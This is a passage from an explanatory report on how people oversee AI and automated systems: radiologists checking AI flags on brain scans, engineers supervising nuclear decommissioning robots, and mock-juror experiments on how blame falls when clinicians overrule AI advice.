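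Cooley complains that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004, published by an aerospace institute before smartphones were common. The complaint is fair, but the FDA could now cite several medical trials instead. These trials support the general concern, but they give less support to the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse, because none of them compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones.

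This matters most for software that does escape regulation. The FDA won't have examined its accuracy before doctors start using it, because the law assumes that doctors can judge each recommendation themselves. That fits the view that the clinician answers for the advice. But if she can review it only in principle, patients have no effective check from either the regulator or her. A hospital could test whether its doctors can review the advice in practice by giving them some cases with wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject. If they reject few, the hospital should treat the software as if nobody were reviewing it, and ask the maker for the kind of evidence a regulator would have wanted.

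### What the radiologist needs

For the brain scan, the radiologist needs different information at different times. Before the hospital buys the software, she or a colleague should see:

- The share of bleeds it finds and the share of clear scans it wrongly flags, with separate figures for groups such as patients who have had brain surgery. The argument for this is mostly arithmetic, since no trial has shown that publishing the figures makes radiologists more accurate.
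- What the software is for and where the maker set its threshold. The pathologists and gynaecologists wanted this kind of information, and the pathologists who received introductory materials changed how they worked.
- The results of a trial run on the hospital's own old scans. Ghassemi and colleagues' case for testing on outside data supports this, as does the fact that the same software can perform differently in different hospitals.

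The separate figures matter most when the software doesn't flag a scan. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans in each group show a bleed, and the software wrongly flags 10% of the clear ones. In patients without earlier surgery, it finds 95% of bleeds, so 5 of 815 unflagged scans show a bleed, or about one in 160. In patients with earlier surgery, it finds only 60%, so 40 of 850 unflagged scans show a bleed, or about one in 21. A radiologist who knew this would check unflagged scans from the second group much more carefully. Knowing the separate figures would also partly solve her problem with the 80% score, because she could ask how often such scores are right in patients who have had surgery.

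The trial run can be small. With 20 old scans of bleeds after surgery, the hospital would expect about one miss if the software found 95% of the bleeds and about eight if it found 60%. But it would need a couple of hundred scans to reliably tell 95% from 90%.

When she reads the scan, she has little time, so she needs information she can use at a glance:

- Whether the software analysed the whole scan. Otherwise she may take a failed transfer for a clear result. The FDA's advice on missing data supports this, and so does common sense, though no trial has tested it.
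- The location of the suspected bleed. She can check it quickly, but the neurosurgeons' results suggest that a heat map will add little to the prediction itself.
- A confidence score, provided that the hospital has checked it. Of the flags with a score of 80%, about 80% should turn out to be bleeds. The Geneva panel wanted confidence scores more than anything else for diagnosis, but there is little evidence about their separate effect on accuracy.
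- A warning if the patient belongs to a group in which the software does badly. The trial of behavioural nudges gives some indirect support for warnings about particular cases.

After an error, she and the hospital need a record of the software's version and threshold, the images it received, what it displayed and what she did next. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the software missed the bleed, never received the scan, or flagged the bleed and was overruled. Support for keeping one comes from the Geneva panel's high rating for audit logs and NHS Resolution's advice to record versions, not from experiments. The hospital could keep the record in its imaging system, which might avoid whatever the panel disliked about putting it in the care plan.

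She also needs to know how many similar bleeds the software has missed, at her own hospital and elsewhere. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) notes that trust in automated systems tends to drop quickly after an error and is hard to restore. But even good software misses some bleeds, so one miss is no reason to stop using it. Several misses in a month among patients with earlier surgery might be a reason to stop.

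Explanations may be more useful at this stage than when she first read the scan, because investigators have time to test them. They could mask a metal clip on the image and rerun the same version of the software. If the software then found the bleed, and masking clips on other scans had the same effect, the clips would be a likely cause of the misses. The hospital could then send every scan with a clip to a second radiologist until the maker fixed the fault.

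## Can engineers keep control of a robot in a nuclear plant, and what must they see?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's flag can look at the scan again, but an engineer who doubts a robot in a shielded room often has only the robot's own cameras and sensors to check it with. If they fail, she may not be able to send anyone in to look. Her control depends on what she can see from outside and how much of the work she has left to the robot.

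### What the robots do now

Most robots in nuclear plants inspect, cut, lift or clean while a person steers them from somewhere safer. Some inspection tools, such as those that check the thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator for cracks, move automatically, but they follow a programmed route through a structure whose dimensions engineers already know.

Decommissioning old sites is less predictable and relies heavily on remote control. Donaldson's *Professor Barry Lennox*, an interview with a Manchester robotics researcher, describes AVEXIS, a robot that inspected the Sellafield silos where old fuel cladding lies under water. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Professor Barry Lennox* (2025), from the same interview, describes MIRRAX, which changes shape to fit through a 15-centimetre opening. Lennox says a low-cost robot now in development will probably just drive a camera around a radioactive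 facility. He hopes to add a laser sensor so it can avoid obstacles by itself.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan also uses remote control for its most dangerous jobs. In March 2025 its owner, TEPCO, began using remotely operated robots to collect sandbags from flooded basements. Workers had put them there after the 2011 accident to absorb radioactive material from the water, and the bags are now too radioactive for people to approach.

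Inspection robots have gone furthest towards autonomy. In a recent 35-day trial at JET, a shut-down fusion experiment near Oxford, a four-legged robot patrolled the building, took readings, avoided people and recharged itself without anyone steering it. The pipe robot described earlier, which steers round obstacles and places its own clamp, would need much stronger supporting evidence than a patrol robot. A patrol robot that misses a reading can usually go back for it, but a badly closed clamp on a live pipe may cause a leak.

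### Seeing a room through a robot

Suppose the engineer drives the pipe robot herself. The robot's camera gives her a flat picture of what is in front of it, so she can't easily judge how far the probe is from the pipe. The robot's arm may hide the clamp just as the clamp closes, and she can't see the cable dragging behind. A second camera on the wall would help, but someone has to install it, which may mean entering the room people are supposed to stay out of.

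Radiation can also damage the cameras. In 2017 TEPCO withdrew a cleaning robot from one of the Fukushima reactors after about two hours because its picture was going dark. Lennox told Uncrewed Systems Technology that the idea of radiation killing robots is mostly a misconception, though true in some cases. The engineer needs to know whether the radiation where her robot is working could disable it.

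Her picture also arrives late, and so do her commands. By the time the robot responds to the stop button, it has travelled roughly this far:

stopping distance = speed × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay) + braking distance

Suppose the robot moves at 20 centimetres a second, the picture is 0.3 seconds old, the engineer takes a second to react and her command takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive. The robot travels 30 centimetres before it starts to brake. If it has to stop within 10 centimetres, including 2 centimetres of braking, it can't go faster than about 5 centimetres a second, and would need more than three minutes to cross a ten-metre room. This is a strong argument for some autonomy, since a robot that detects a pipe with its own sensor can brake without waiting for her.

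When a robot fails, the engineer supervising it may have no way to reach it. In 2011 a robot called Quince lost contact with its operators inside a Fukushima reactor building after a problem with its communication cable, and TEPCO had to leave it there. In 2015 another robot got stuck inside a containment vessel, the steel shell around a reactor, and TEPCO abandoned it too. A stranded robot can also block the route for the next one.

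Giving the robot more of the work reduces some of these problems but makes it harder for the engineer to keep track of what is happening. While she steers, she has to notice the fallen bracket. Once the robot steers round brackets by itself, she can miss one without consequence unless the robot misses it too. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe this as a conundrum in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice something critical and step in effectively.

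In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) argues that more automation helps more while it works but does more harm when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The comparison is persuasive, but much of the evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in one influential analysis included anyone who wasn't a student. In 2020 they reported an experiment in a nuclear simulator in which the expected trade-off did not appear. Experienced operators may keep track of automated work better than students do, although an experienced nuclear engineer may still be new to robots.

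### Seeing through the machine and seeing into it

Control-room researchers call part of the remedy automation transparency. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, define it as the principle that operators should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, performance, inner workings and effects, which they call "seeing into" the automation.

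Engineers who build remote-controlled machines often use "transparent" in almost the opposite sense, to describe a machine the operator hardly notices, so that she feels as if she were working on the pipe with her own hands. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing through" the machine. The supervisor of a pipe robot needs some of both kinds of transparency. While she steers, she needs sharp pictures, short delays and a feeling for how hard the probe is pressing. When the robot chooses its own route, she needs to know which route it has chosen.

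Hiding automation from its operators can be disastrous. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing up too steeply. The company assumed the software would work reliably in the background and left it out of the pilots' manual. In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they couldn't see or understand.

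Even so, they don't conclude that operators should see everything. A car's electronic stability control brakes individual wheels without giving the driver a reason, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Too much information can overload operators and distract them from their main task. For the pipe robot, the small adjustments that keep its tracks from slipping can probably stay in the background. But the engineer should see any decision to take a different route to the pipe, because they may have information about that route that the robot lacks.

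Some robot software will be too complex for the engineer to understand fully. For such software, Skraaning and colleagues suggest aiming for "attainable comprehension", a simplified account that lets operators justify their trust in the system. They found no established method for designing one. A simplified account can also mislead, as heat maps on scans sometimes do.

### What happened in the control-room simulator

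Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested whether operators perform better when they can see what the automation is doing. They ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. Their evidence is unusually relevant because most studies of the subject recruit students or members of the public.

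The first two experiments concerned small automatic devices spread around the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that prevent equipment from operating in unsafe conditions. Crews used either traditional displays or displays that showed more of what these devices were doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the additions included signs of automatic activity next to the pumps and valves involved, separate screens for detail, and spoken messages.

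In the third experiment, automation carried out the procedures for starting up the plant from cold. The crew monitored the automation and intervened when it was interrupted. Some crews had extra screens that listed the automation's past and current actions, the remaining steps and any alerts. Without those screens, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings. The table gives the effects of showing operators more information, as van de Merwe and colleagues summarise them.

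| What the researchers measured | Small devices (experiments 1 and 2) | Automated start-up (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something in the plant was off course | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the task's goals | Better | No difference |
| How hard the work felt | Easier | No difference |
| Awareness of the situation | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |
| Checking information about the plant | Not reported | Less checking |

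In experiment 2, operators' awareness improved when spoken messages about equipment failures included both what had failed and why. In experiment 1, messages that covered only what had failed made no difference.

Experiment 3 is more worrying for designers of robot supervisors' screens. Crews who had the extra displays, which were meant to help them supervise the automation, noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less. They may have watched the displays of what the automation was doing instead of the plant itself. The experiment can't confirm this, because it differed from the earlier ones in several ways at once, including the task and the screen design. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers shouldn't assume that what works for small devices will work for automation that takes over whole procedures.

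### From reactor operators to robot supervisors

Reactor operators and robot supervisors are both trained professionals who watch a machine from a distance, in an industry that expects them to follow procedures and ask before they improvise. But a reactor crew has several people and many sensors that work independently of the automation, while an engineer supervising a robot may work alone and have only the robot's own cameras. Much of what a reactor crew watches also changes over minutes or hours, whereas a robot can hit a pipe in a second.

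The pipe robot's simple automatic functions, such as braking before an obstacle, resemble the devices in the first two experiments, so showing them clearly would probably help. When the robot does the whole repair by itself, the engineer is more like the crews watching the automated start-up, where showing more did not help. Her screen should probably show the plant's own readings, such as pipe pressure and the radiation level in the room, next to the robot's reports.

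Studies of people supervising unmanned vehicles are more encouraging. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, including the nuclear ones, and found that transparency generally helped people who were judging a machine's proposals or supervising it. In some experiments, people better understood what a drone was doing when they could see its past, present and planned flight path. But when supervisors of a simple ground robot already received messages about what it perceived and did, adding the expected result of each action made no difference to their awareness. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who weren't experts in the task.

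In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people accepted or rejected automated advice about unmanned vehicles more accurately and quickly when they could see more of the reasoning behind it. Feedback urging them to slow down and check when their trust was inappropriate did not affect their accuracy.

Another experiment suggests that it matters when people learn about a system. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked people to avoid collisions between simulated ships with help from an imperfect decision aid. Participants did better if they learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid took into account. Showing them the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not help. This fits the engineer's job fairly well, because she has hours to study the robot before she authorises its entry but only seconds to do so once it is moving.

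*Transparent systems, opaque results* also cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency made people working with automation considerably more accurate and somewhat faster, but also more dependent on it. That dependence can do harm when the robot is wrong, and the engineer has fewer ways to discover the error when the robot is working in a room nobody can enter.

### Asking a robot why

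A robot could answer the engineer's questions when she has them, instead of showing her everything all the time. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for this. A program called a belief-desire-intention agent makes the robot's high-level decisions. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true of itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Engineers write its plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them based on its beliefs. Machine learning does narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in a picture. The agent reasons in explicit logical steps, so a second program can use a record of those steps to explain a decision.

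Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste and measures the radiation near the drums.

1. The robot is driving from point A to point B when its sensors detect something in the way.
2. The agent forms the belief that there is an obstacle. It has a rule against collisions, so it drops its plan and goes to point C.
3. The operator asks why it went to C instead of B.
4. The explaining program finds the sensor reading, the belief and the rule in its records and reports them, ideally with a picture of the supposed obstacle.

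The operator needs the picture because an explanation may be perfectly faithful to the agent's reasoning even when the "obstacle" was only a shadow. The operator can discover that mistake from the picture but not from the reasoning.

The robot could also answer questions about things it hasn't done. An inspector might ask why it can't go to point X, which is too close to a drum. The agent tests the instruction without moving the robot, finds that a rule forbids it and reports the rule. This is especially useful to an engineer, whose main decision comes before the robot moves. She could ask why the pipe robot can't open a clamp that is holding a leak closed, and refuse to let the robot in if she found that it could. But the answer covers only what the agent would choose. If the robot's estimate of its position is off by half a metre, it may end up beside the drum while the estimate still puts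 it at a safe distance.

Luckcuck and colleagues present a design on paper, so its benefits for operators are still untested. They warn that too much detail could slow operators down at a critical moment, and recommend asking everyone who will depend on the explanations what they need.

In *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022), Taylor, Jay and colleagues interviewed people with a stake in such systems. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the researchers gave 16 interviewees scenarios from safety-critical nuclear environments, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with how people explain things to one another. Sixteen interviews can reveal needs that designers overlooked, but they can't establish how common those needs are or whether meeting them would prevent accidents.

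The comparison with human explanations is important because people usually leave out most of the causes. If a colleague asks the engineer why she cancelled an entry, she might say that the radiation was too high, without mentioning that the robot was charged and the door was working. That is helpful in conversation, but an accident investigator may need to know about the door. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the report of a research seminar, allows for this difference by defining something as an explanation only for a particular audience.

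A more specific question can get a shorter answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends an earlier method so that an agent can answer "why did you do this instead of that?" In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. If asked why it took its own card instead of someone else's, the agent gives only two of those parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the method made explanations significantly shorter.

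It is less certain whether the answers help people. Winikoff's experiment with human participants found some evidence that people preferred the shorter, contrastive answers and that these increased their trust, their feeling of understanding and their confidence that the system was correct. Greater trust doesn't mean that people rely on the system appropriately, however. The experiment also found no clear benefit from having an explanation, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

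Explanations after a failure have a similar problem. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes an online experiment in which people watched videos of a remote robot that failed to complete an inspection. Explanations that included the history of events increased people's trust and confidence and helped them understand the robot accurately, but only if they also included the context. Without context, some explanations left people confident in a mistaken understanding. If the pipe robot reports only that it "turned back after detecting an obstacle", the engineer may assume a fallen bracket was in the way when the cause was steam on the lens.

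### Automation bias in nuclear work

Nuclear engineers can over-rely on automation, just as clinicians do. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) examines this danger for people who use AI to help review safety documents. The engineer watching the pipe robot faces it too. She might assume all is well because no warning has appeared, or approve a clamp position that her own drawings show to be wrong.

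Few regulators or companies use AI for nuclear safety reviews yet, so there is little direct evidence from them. Stein relies mainly on medicine, aviation and the military. In one aviation study, pilots said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so when they got one in a simulator. It would therefore be unwise to rely on an engineer's assurance that she would overrule the robot. Training can reduce the problem, particularly if trainees experience deliberate failures of the automation as well as being warned that it can fail. The robot should therefore misplace the clamp in some of the engineer's practice runs.

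Stein also cites experiments in which people made fewer such mistakes when they felt personally accountable. Just following procedures did not protect them as well, and teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed. These findings give some support to making one named engineer responsible for each entry. An on-screen message telling Liu and Wu's physicians that they were fully responsible did not make them more accurate, but it may not have made them feel accountable. Feeling accountable also can't help an engineer notice a crack that her camera doesn't show.

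Other people's automation bias can also affect an engineer. Suppose the licensee's reviewers use AI to check the robot's safety case, and the AI doesn't flag that nobody tested the clamp on wet pipes. If the reviewers take the lack of a warning to mean there is no problem, the engineer will receive an approved document with the gap still in it. Stein recommends that people verify such work independently and regularly do reviews without AI to keep up their skills.

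American quality rules partly limit this kind of reliance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) explains that software in safety-critical systems must have a documented design, thorough tests and fully traceable logic. The logic of large language models is hard to trace, which has largely confined AI in American nuclear facilities to roles that don't affect safety. Najar and Wang (2026) already look beyond such roles in *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, proposing models that would help operators recognise faults during an accident, when they would have little time to question the advice.

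### The wrong pipes at Fukushima

Supervision can fail before a robot moves. In August 2024 TEPCO was about to take its first sample of melted fuel from the Unit 2 reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, and it wanted less than three grams. It needed to know what the debris was made of before it could plan how to remove the rest of the estimated 880 tonnes in the plant's three damaged reactors.

The machine, which was not autonomous, resembled a telescopic fishing rod with a gripper at the end. Workers would push it into the containment vessel using five 1.5-metre pipes, which they had to connect behind it in a set order. Operators in a separate control room would then extend the rod and lower the gripper by remote control.

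On 22 August, as the job was starting, workers noticed that the pipes were in the wrong order, and TEPCO stopped the work. Contractors had lined up the pipes in late July, wearing full-face masks and heavy protective clothing in an area where radiation limited how long they could stay. TEPCO's staff had not checked the order on site. The company had left that to its contractors, and the main one, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had not confirmed it either.

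TEPCO's inquiry found that those in charge had concentrated on the difficult, remote-controlled part of the job and given too little attention to ordinary preparations such as moving pipes. The company reviewed the remaining steps for similar gaps and promised that its own employees would join on-site checks. It restarted the work on 10 September.

A better control screen would not have prevented the mistake, because the pipes were outside the machine and the control room operators were not involved in arranging them. Someone needed to compare the pipes with the drawing. TEPCO remained responsible for its contractors' work, but its managers had not assigned a particular person to make that check. The workers noticed the error and the company stopped before the machine went in, when the error was still easy to correct.

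A week after the restart, pictures from cameras at the tip of the machine stopped reaching the control room. TEPCO halted again and replaced the cameras, which took until late October. It recovered about 0.7 grams of debris on 7 November and a second, smaller sample in April 2025. The camera failure delayed the work by nearly six weeks, but if the operators had continued without those views, they might have stranded the machine in the only opening.

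### What the engineer needs for the pipe repair

Before she authorises the pipe robot's entry, the engineer has time to read and ask questions, and she can still refuse. She should have:

- **The limits within which the maker tested the robot.** These should cover the sizes of pipe, the radiation, the light, the wet surfaces and the radio delay. The number of tests matters too. If the robot closed the clamp correctly in all of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, even if the trials closely resembled the real job.
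- **A list of the ways it can fail.** Researchers at the University of York prepared one for a robot that learns by trial and error, in a project funded by a British nuclear robotics partnership. They identified the robot's functions, how each could fail and how serious the result would be. For the clamp, she should know what happens if it doesn't close, closes too early, closes in the wrong place or opens when nobody asked it to.
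- **Practice with failures.** A simulation of the room would let her see the robot lose its signal or misjudge a distance, and let her ask what it would refuse to do.
- **A check of the actual equipment.** Someone from the licensee should compare the robot, its tools and its cables with the drawings on the day, which TEPCO didn't do. The engineer also needs a plan for getting the robot out if it stops.

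While the robot is working, she needs much less information, but it has to be current.

- **State.** She should see where the robot is, how hard the clamp is pressing and how old the picture is. A frozen picture looks just like a robot standing still. The pipe's pressure and the room's radiation level should come from the plant's own instruments where possible, so that she isn't relying entirely on the robot's account of its work.
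- **Intention.** The screen should show the robot's next movement early enough for her to stop it. The drone experiments give some support for displaying a planned path.
- **Confidence.** Pharmer and colleagues' results suggest that a percentage on her screen may not help. It would probably be more useful for the robot to stop and ask her when it is too unsure of where the pipe is, provided that tests have shown it to be unsure at the right times.
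- **A safe stop for each stage of the job.** The table gives some plausible settings, which the licensee's engineers would have to test.

| Stage | What the stop button should make the robot do |
|---|---|
| Driving across the room | Brake and stay where it is |
| Pressing the probe to the pipe | Draw the probe back slightly, then hold still |
| Closing the clamp on a leak | Hold the pressure it has reached, without letting go |
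| Leaving by a narrow doorway | Clear the doorway if it can do so safely, then stop |

The robot also has to reach a safe state without her if the radio link fails, since the button won't work then.

Afterwards, she and the investigators need a reliable record. In 2017 Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store the robot's sensor readings and the internal state of its control system. Because their own design gathers all the robot's information in one place, Luckcuck and colleagues compare it to this proposal.

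For the pipe repair, such an event data recorder should store the sensor readings, the robot's planned and actual movements, and its software version. It should also store what the engineer saw on her screen and every command she gave, with times from synchronised clocks. Like an aircraft's recorder, it has to survive an accident, but its data must also be available if nobody can retrieve the robot. The robot should therefore send a copy out of the room as it works, and keep its own in case the link fails.

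Suppose the robot cracks the pipe. The engineer says she pressed the button in time, and the maker says the robot stopped as soon as it received the command. Both could be telling the truth. If the record shows that the command took two seconds to arrive instead of the usual 0.2, investigators can look for the fault in the radio link.

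## Whom jurors blame when the clinician and the AI disagree

Good records can clear an engineer who pressed the stop button in time, but they can also damage a radiologist's defence if they show that the software flagged a bleed and she reported a clear scan. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, and a patient's lawyer could later ask for them. In the United States, a lay jury may then have to decide whether the radiologist was careless to overrule the flag. Researchers have given members of the public invented cases to test how jurors would react.

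### Few real cases

These experiments matter a lot because there are few real cases to learn from. Most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Experts cited in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) say there are few established precedents on AI in a field like radiology.

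Jurors' opinions also affect settlements, because both sides bargain based on what they expect a jury to decide. Suppose a family would receive $1 million if they won at trial. If the lawyers put the family's chance of winning at 50%, the claim is worth about $500,000 before legal costs. If they then learn that the software had flagged the bleed and raise their estimate to 70%, the claim is worth about $700,000, and the hospital's insurer will probably offer more.

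The Alabama heart-screening case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), is one of the few lawsuits to reach a published decision. A widow sued two HeartWise companies, another health company and two doctors over her husband's death. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court of Alabama upheld part of that ruling, reversed the rest and sent the case back. The developer escaped liability, so the revived part presumably concerned the doctors or the other company. The suit dates from 2017, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat current diagnostic AI.

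In a more recent case, a pastor sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026 over prolonged reliance on ChatGPT. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI in Health Care*, considers it the first test of whether product liability and negligence claims, combined with new state laws on licensing and AI disclosure, can apply to a chatbot's design. Even a clear ruling would give radiologists little guidance on overriding an AI's flag.

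Insurers' data don't fill the gap. *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a survey by the insurer Beazley, which found that what digital health executives fear differs from what actually drives claims. In another survey, seven of 13 insurers reported more AI-related claims over the past year, but they insure law firms (Bolivar, *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*). The legal website Enjuris says malpractice claims involving diagnostic AI rose about 14% between 2022 and 2024. That figure is hard to trace to any dataset, and it could reflect as little as one additional claim, from seven to eight.

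The best American record of malpractice payments includes cases that never led to a public decision. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of 399,568 payments from this record, from 1990 to 2024. Payments often come years after the error, so few of these are likely to involve recent AI.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

The most informative experiments come from a group at Brown University led by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and the radiology researcher Grayson Baird. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, they asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient or his family was suing. In one case she missed a bleed on a brain scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, and in the other she missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

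A missed, delayed or incorrect reading was the cause of 82.9% of 1,165 American suits that named a radiologist between 2008 and 2018, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Diagnostic errors drive 83% of this specialty's malpractice claims*.

Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five versions of each case. The radiologist made the same mistake in all five, and only the information about AI changed. Participants then answered one question, whether she had met her duty of care. The table shows how many said no, and so sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

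| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI found the bleed that the radiologist had missed, about 17 percentage points more people sided with the patient than when there was no AI. For the cancer, the increase was about 13 points. When the AI also missed the abnormality, this helped the radiologist little, and the small differences from the version without AI could be due to chance.

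It is partly reasonable to blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed that the AI flagged. If the software detects a bleed, that is some evidence that it was visible, and a careful radiologist would look again at a spot the software had marked. But the flag doesn't make the bleed any easier to see, and software sometimes detects things that most competent radiologists would miss. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right.

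### What the error rates changed

In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. That is slightly lower than the share when no AI was used, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the cancer case, the same information changed the share by less than six points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two diseases and outcomes as differing in severity.

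Bernstein and colleagues think the error rates worked by reminding people that AI is imperfect. That explains the effect of the 50% figure well, since a flag that is right only half the time is weak grounds for calling someone careless. It explains the effect of the 1% figure less well. Software that is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears is very reliable, so participants may have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

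The same good product could have both error rates. In the earlier invented example, 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a bleed, and the software flagged 95 of them along with 90 clear scans. Almost half of its flags were therefore wrong, as were 0.6% of its "clear" results. The patient's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that the software finds 95% of bleeds, while the radiologist's lawyer could truthfully say that almost half of its flags are false alarms. A juror who heard only one of these figures could badly misjudge how careless the radiologist had been.

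A hospital that has measured its software's error rates could therefore help a radiologist explain afterwards why she didn't accept a flag.

### One reading or two

In March 2026 Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published a second experiment, in *Nature Health*, on whether the order of work affects blame. They gave 282 people a stroke case much like the earlier one, but with an AI that correctly flagged the bleed. The radiologist still reported a clear scan, and the clot-dissolving drug left the patient with permanent brain damage.

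In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

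The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment who blamed a radiologist working without AI. Reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of the extra blame for overruling a correct flag.

It isn't clear why. The radiologist in the second version put in more effort and also formed an opinion before the software could influence it, and participants may have given her credit for either. A hospital would want to know which, because a quick second look after the flag takes much less time than an unaided reading of every scan. The experiment also doesn't show whether a double reading would help her if the AI had missed the bleed too.

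Reading a scan twice could protect radiologists in court without protecting patients. The experiment with veterinary radiologists suggested that a radiologist who first commits to "no bleed" may find it harder to change her mind when the AI correctly flags one. The mock jurors knew only that she had looked twice, not whether doing so catches more bleeds.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, told Penn State that such findings can help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product, what routine its doctors should follow and whether to settle a claim. Bettelheim points out that radiologists may not have time to check everything twice. Much of AI's appeal in screening is that it reduces the number of readings.

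### The chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an earlier experiment on what happens when AI recommends an unusual treatment. The researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a dose five times higher. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version.

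Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. A higher score means less blame.

| The AI recommended | The doctor | The advice was | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted it | Wrong | 5.77 |
| Higher dose | Accepted it | Wrong | 5.09 |
| Higher dose | Rejected it and gave the standard dose | Right | 4.55 |
| Standard dose | Rejected it and gave the higher dose | Right | 3.87 |

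Participants blamed doctors less for following wrong advice from the AI than for rejecting right advice. They also considered whether the treatment was standard. The doctor who gave the higher dose went against both the AI's advice and standard care, and got the lowest rating. The ratings did not form two clusters, which Tobia and colleagues would have expected if some participants cared only about the AI's advice and others only about standard care.

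The middle two rows are the most surprising. As described earlier, Sara Gerke warned that a doctor who departs from accepted practice on an AI's advice takes a legal risk that she could avoid by ignoring it. But participants in this experiment were slightly more forgiving of the doctor who gave five times the normal dose because the AI recommended it than of the one who ignored that advice and gave the normal dose. The difference was small, and a judge or an expert witness might see the two doctors differently. Still, a doctor shouldn't assume that a jury will side with her because she followed accepted practice.

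Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they had understood the case. That left 1,356 people, in groups of 284 to 401. If the groups started out equal in size, people who read about a doctor rejecting advice failed the checks more often, which could have distorted the comparison. They report similar results with everyone included, so the exclusions probably don't explain the main finding.

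In both the chemotherapy and radiology experiments, participants blamed a doctor more for harming a patient by rejecting correct AI advice than for making the same mistake as the AI. The experiments used different diseases and questions and recruited participants several years apart, so the pattern is probably not specific to one scenario. But the chemotherapy experiment had no version without AI, so it can't show whether people blame a doctor less for following wrong advice than for making the same mistake on her own. The radiology results suggest that following wrong advice does little to reduce blame.

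### The incentive to order another test

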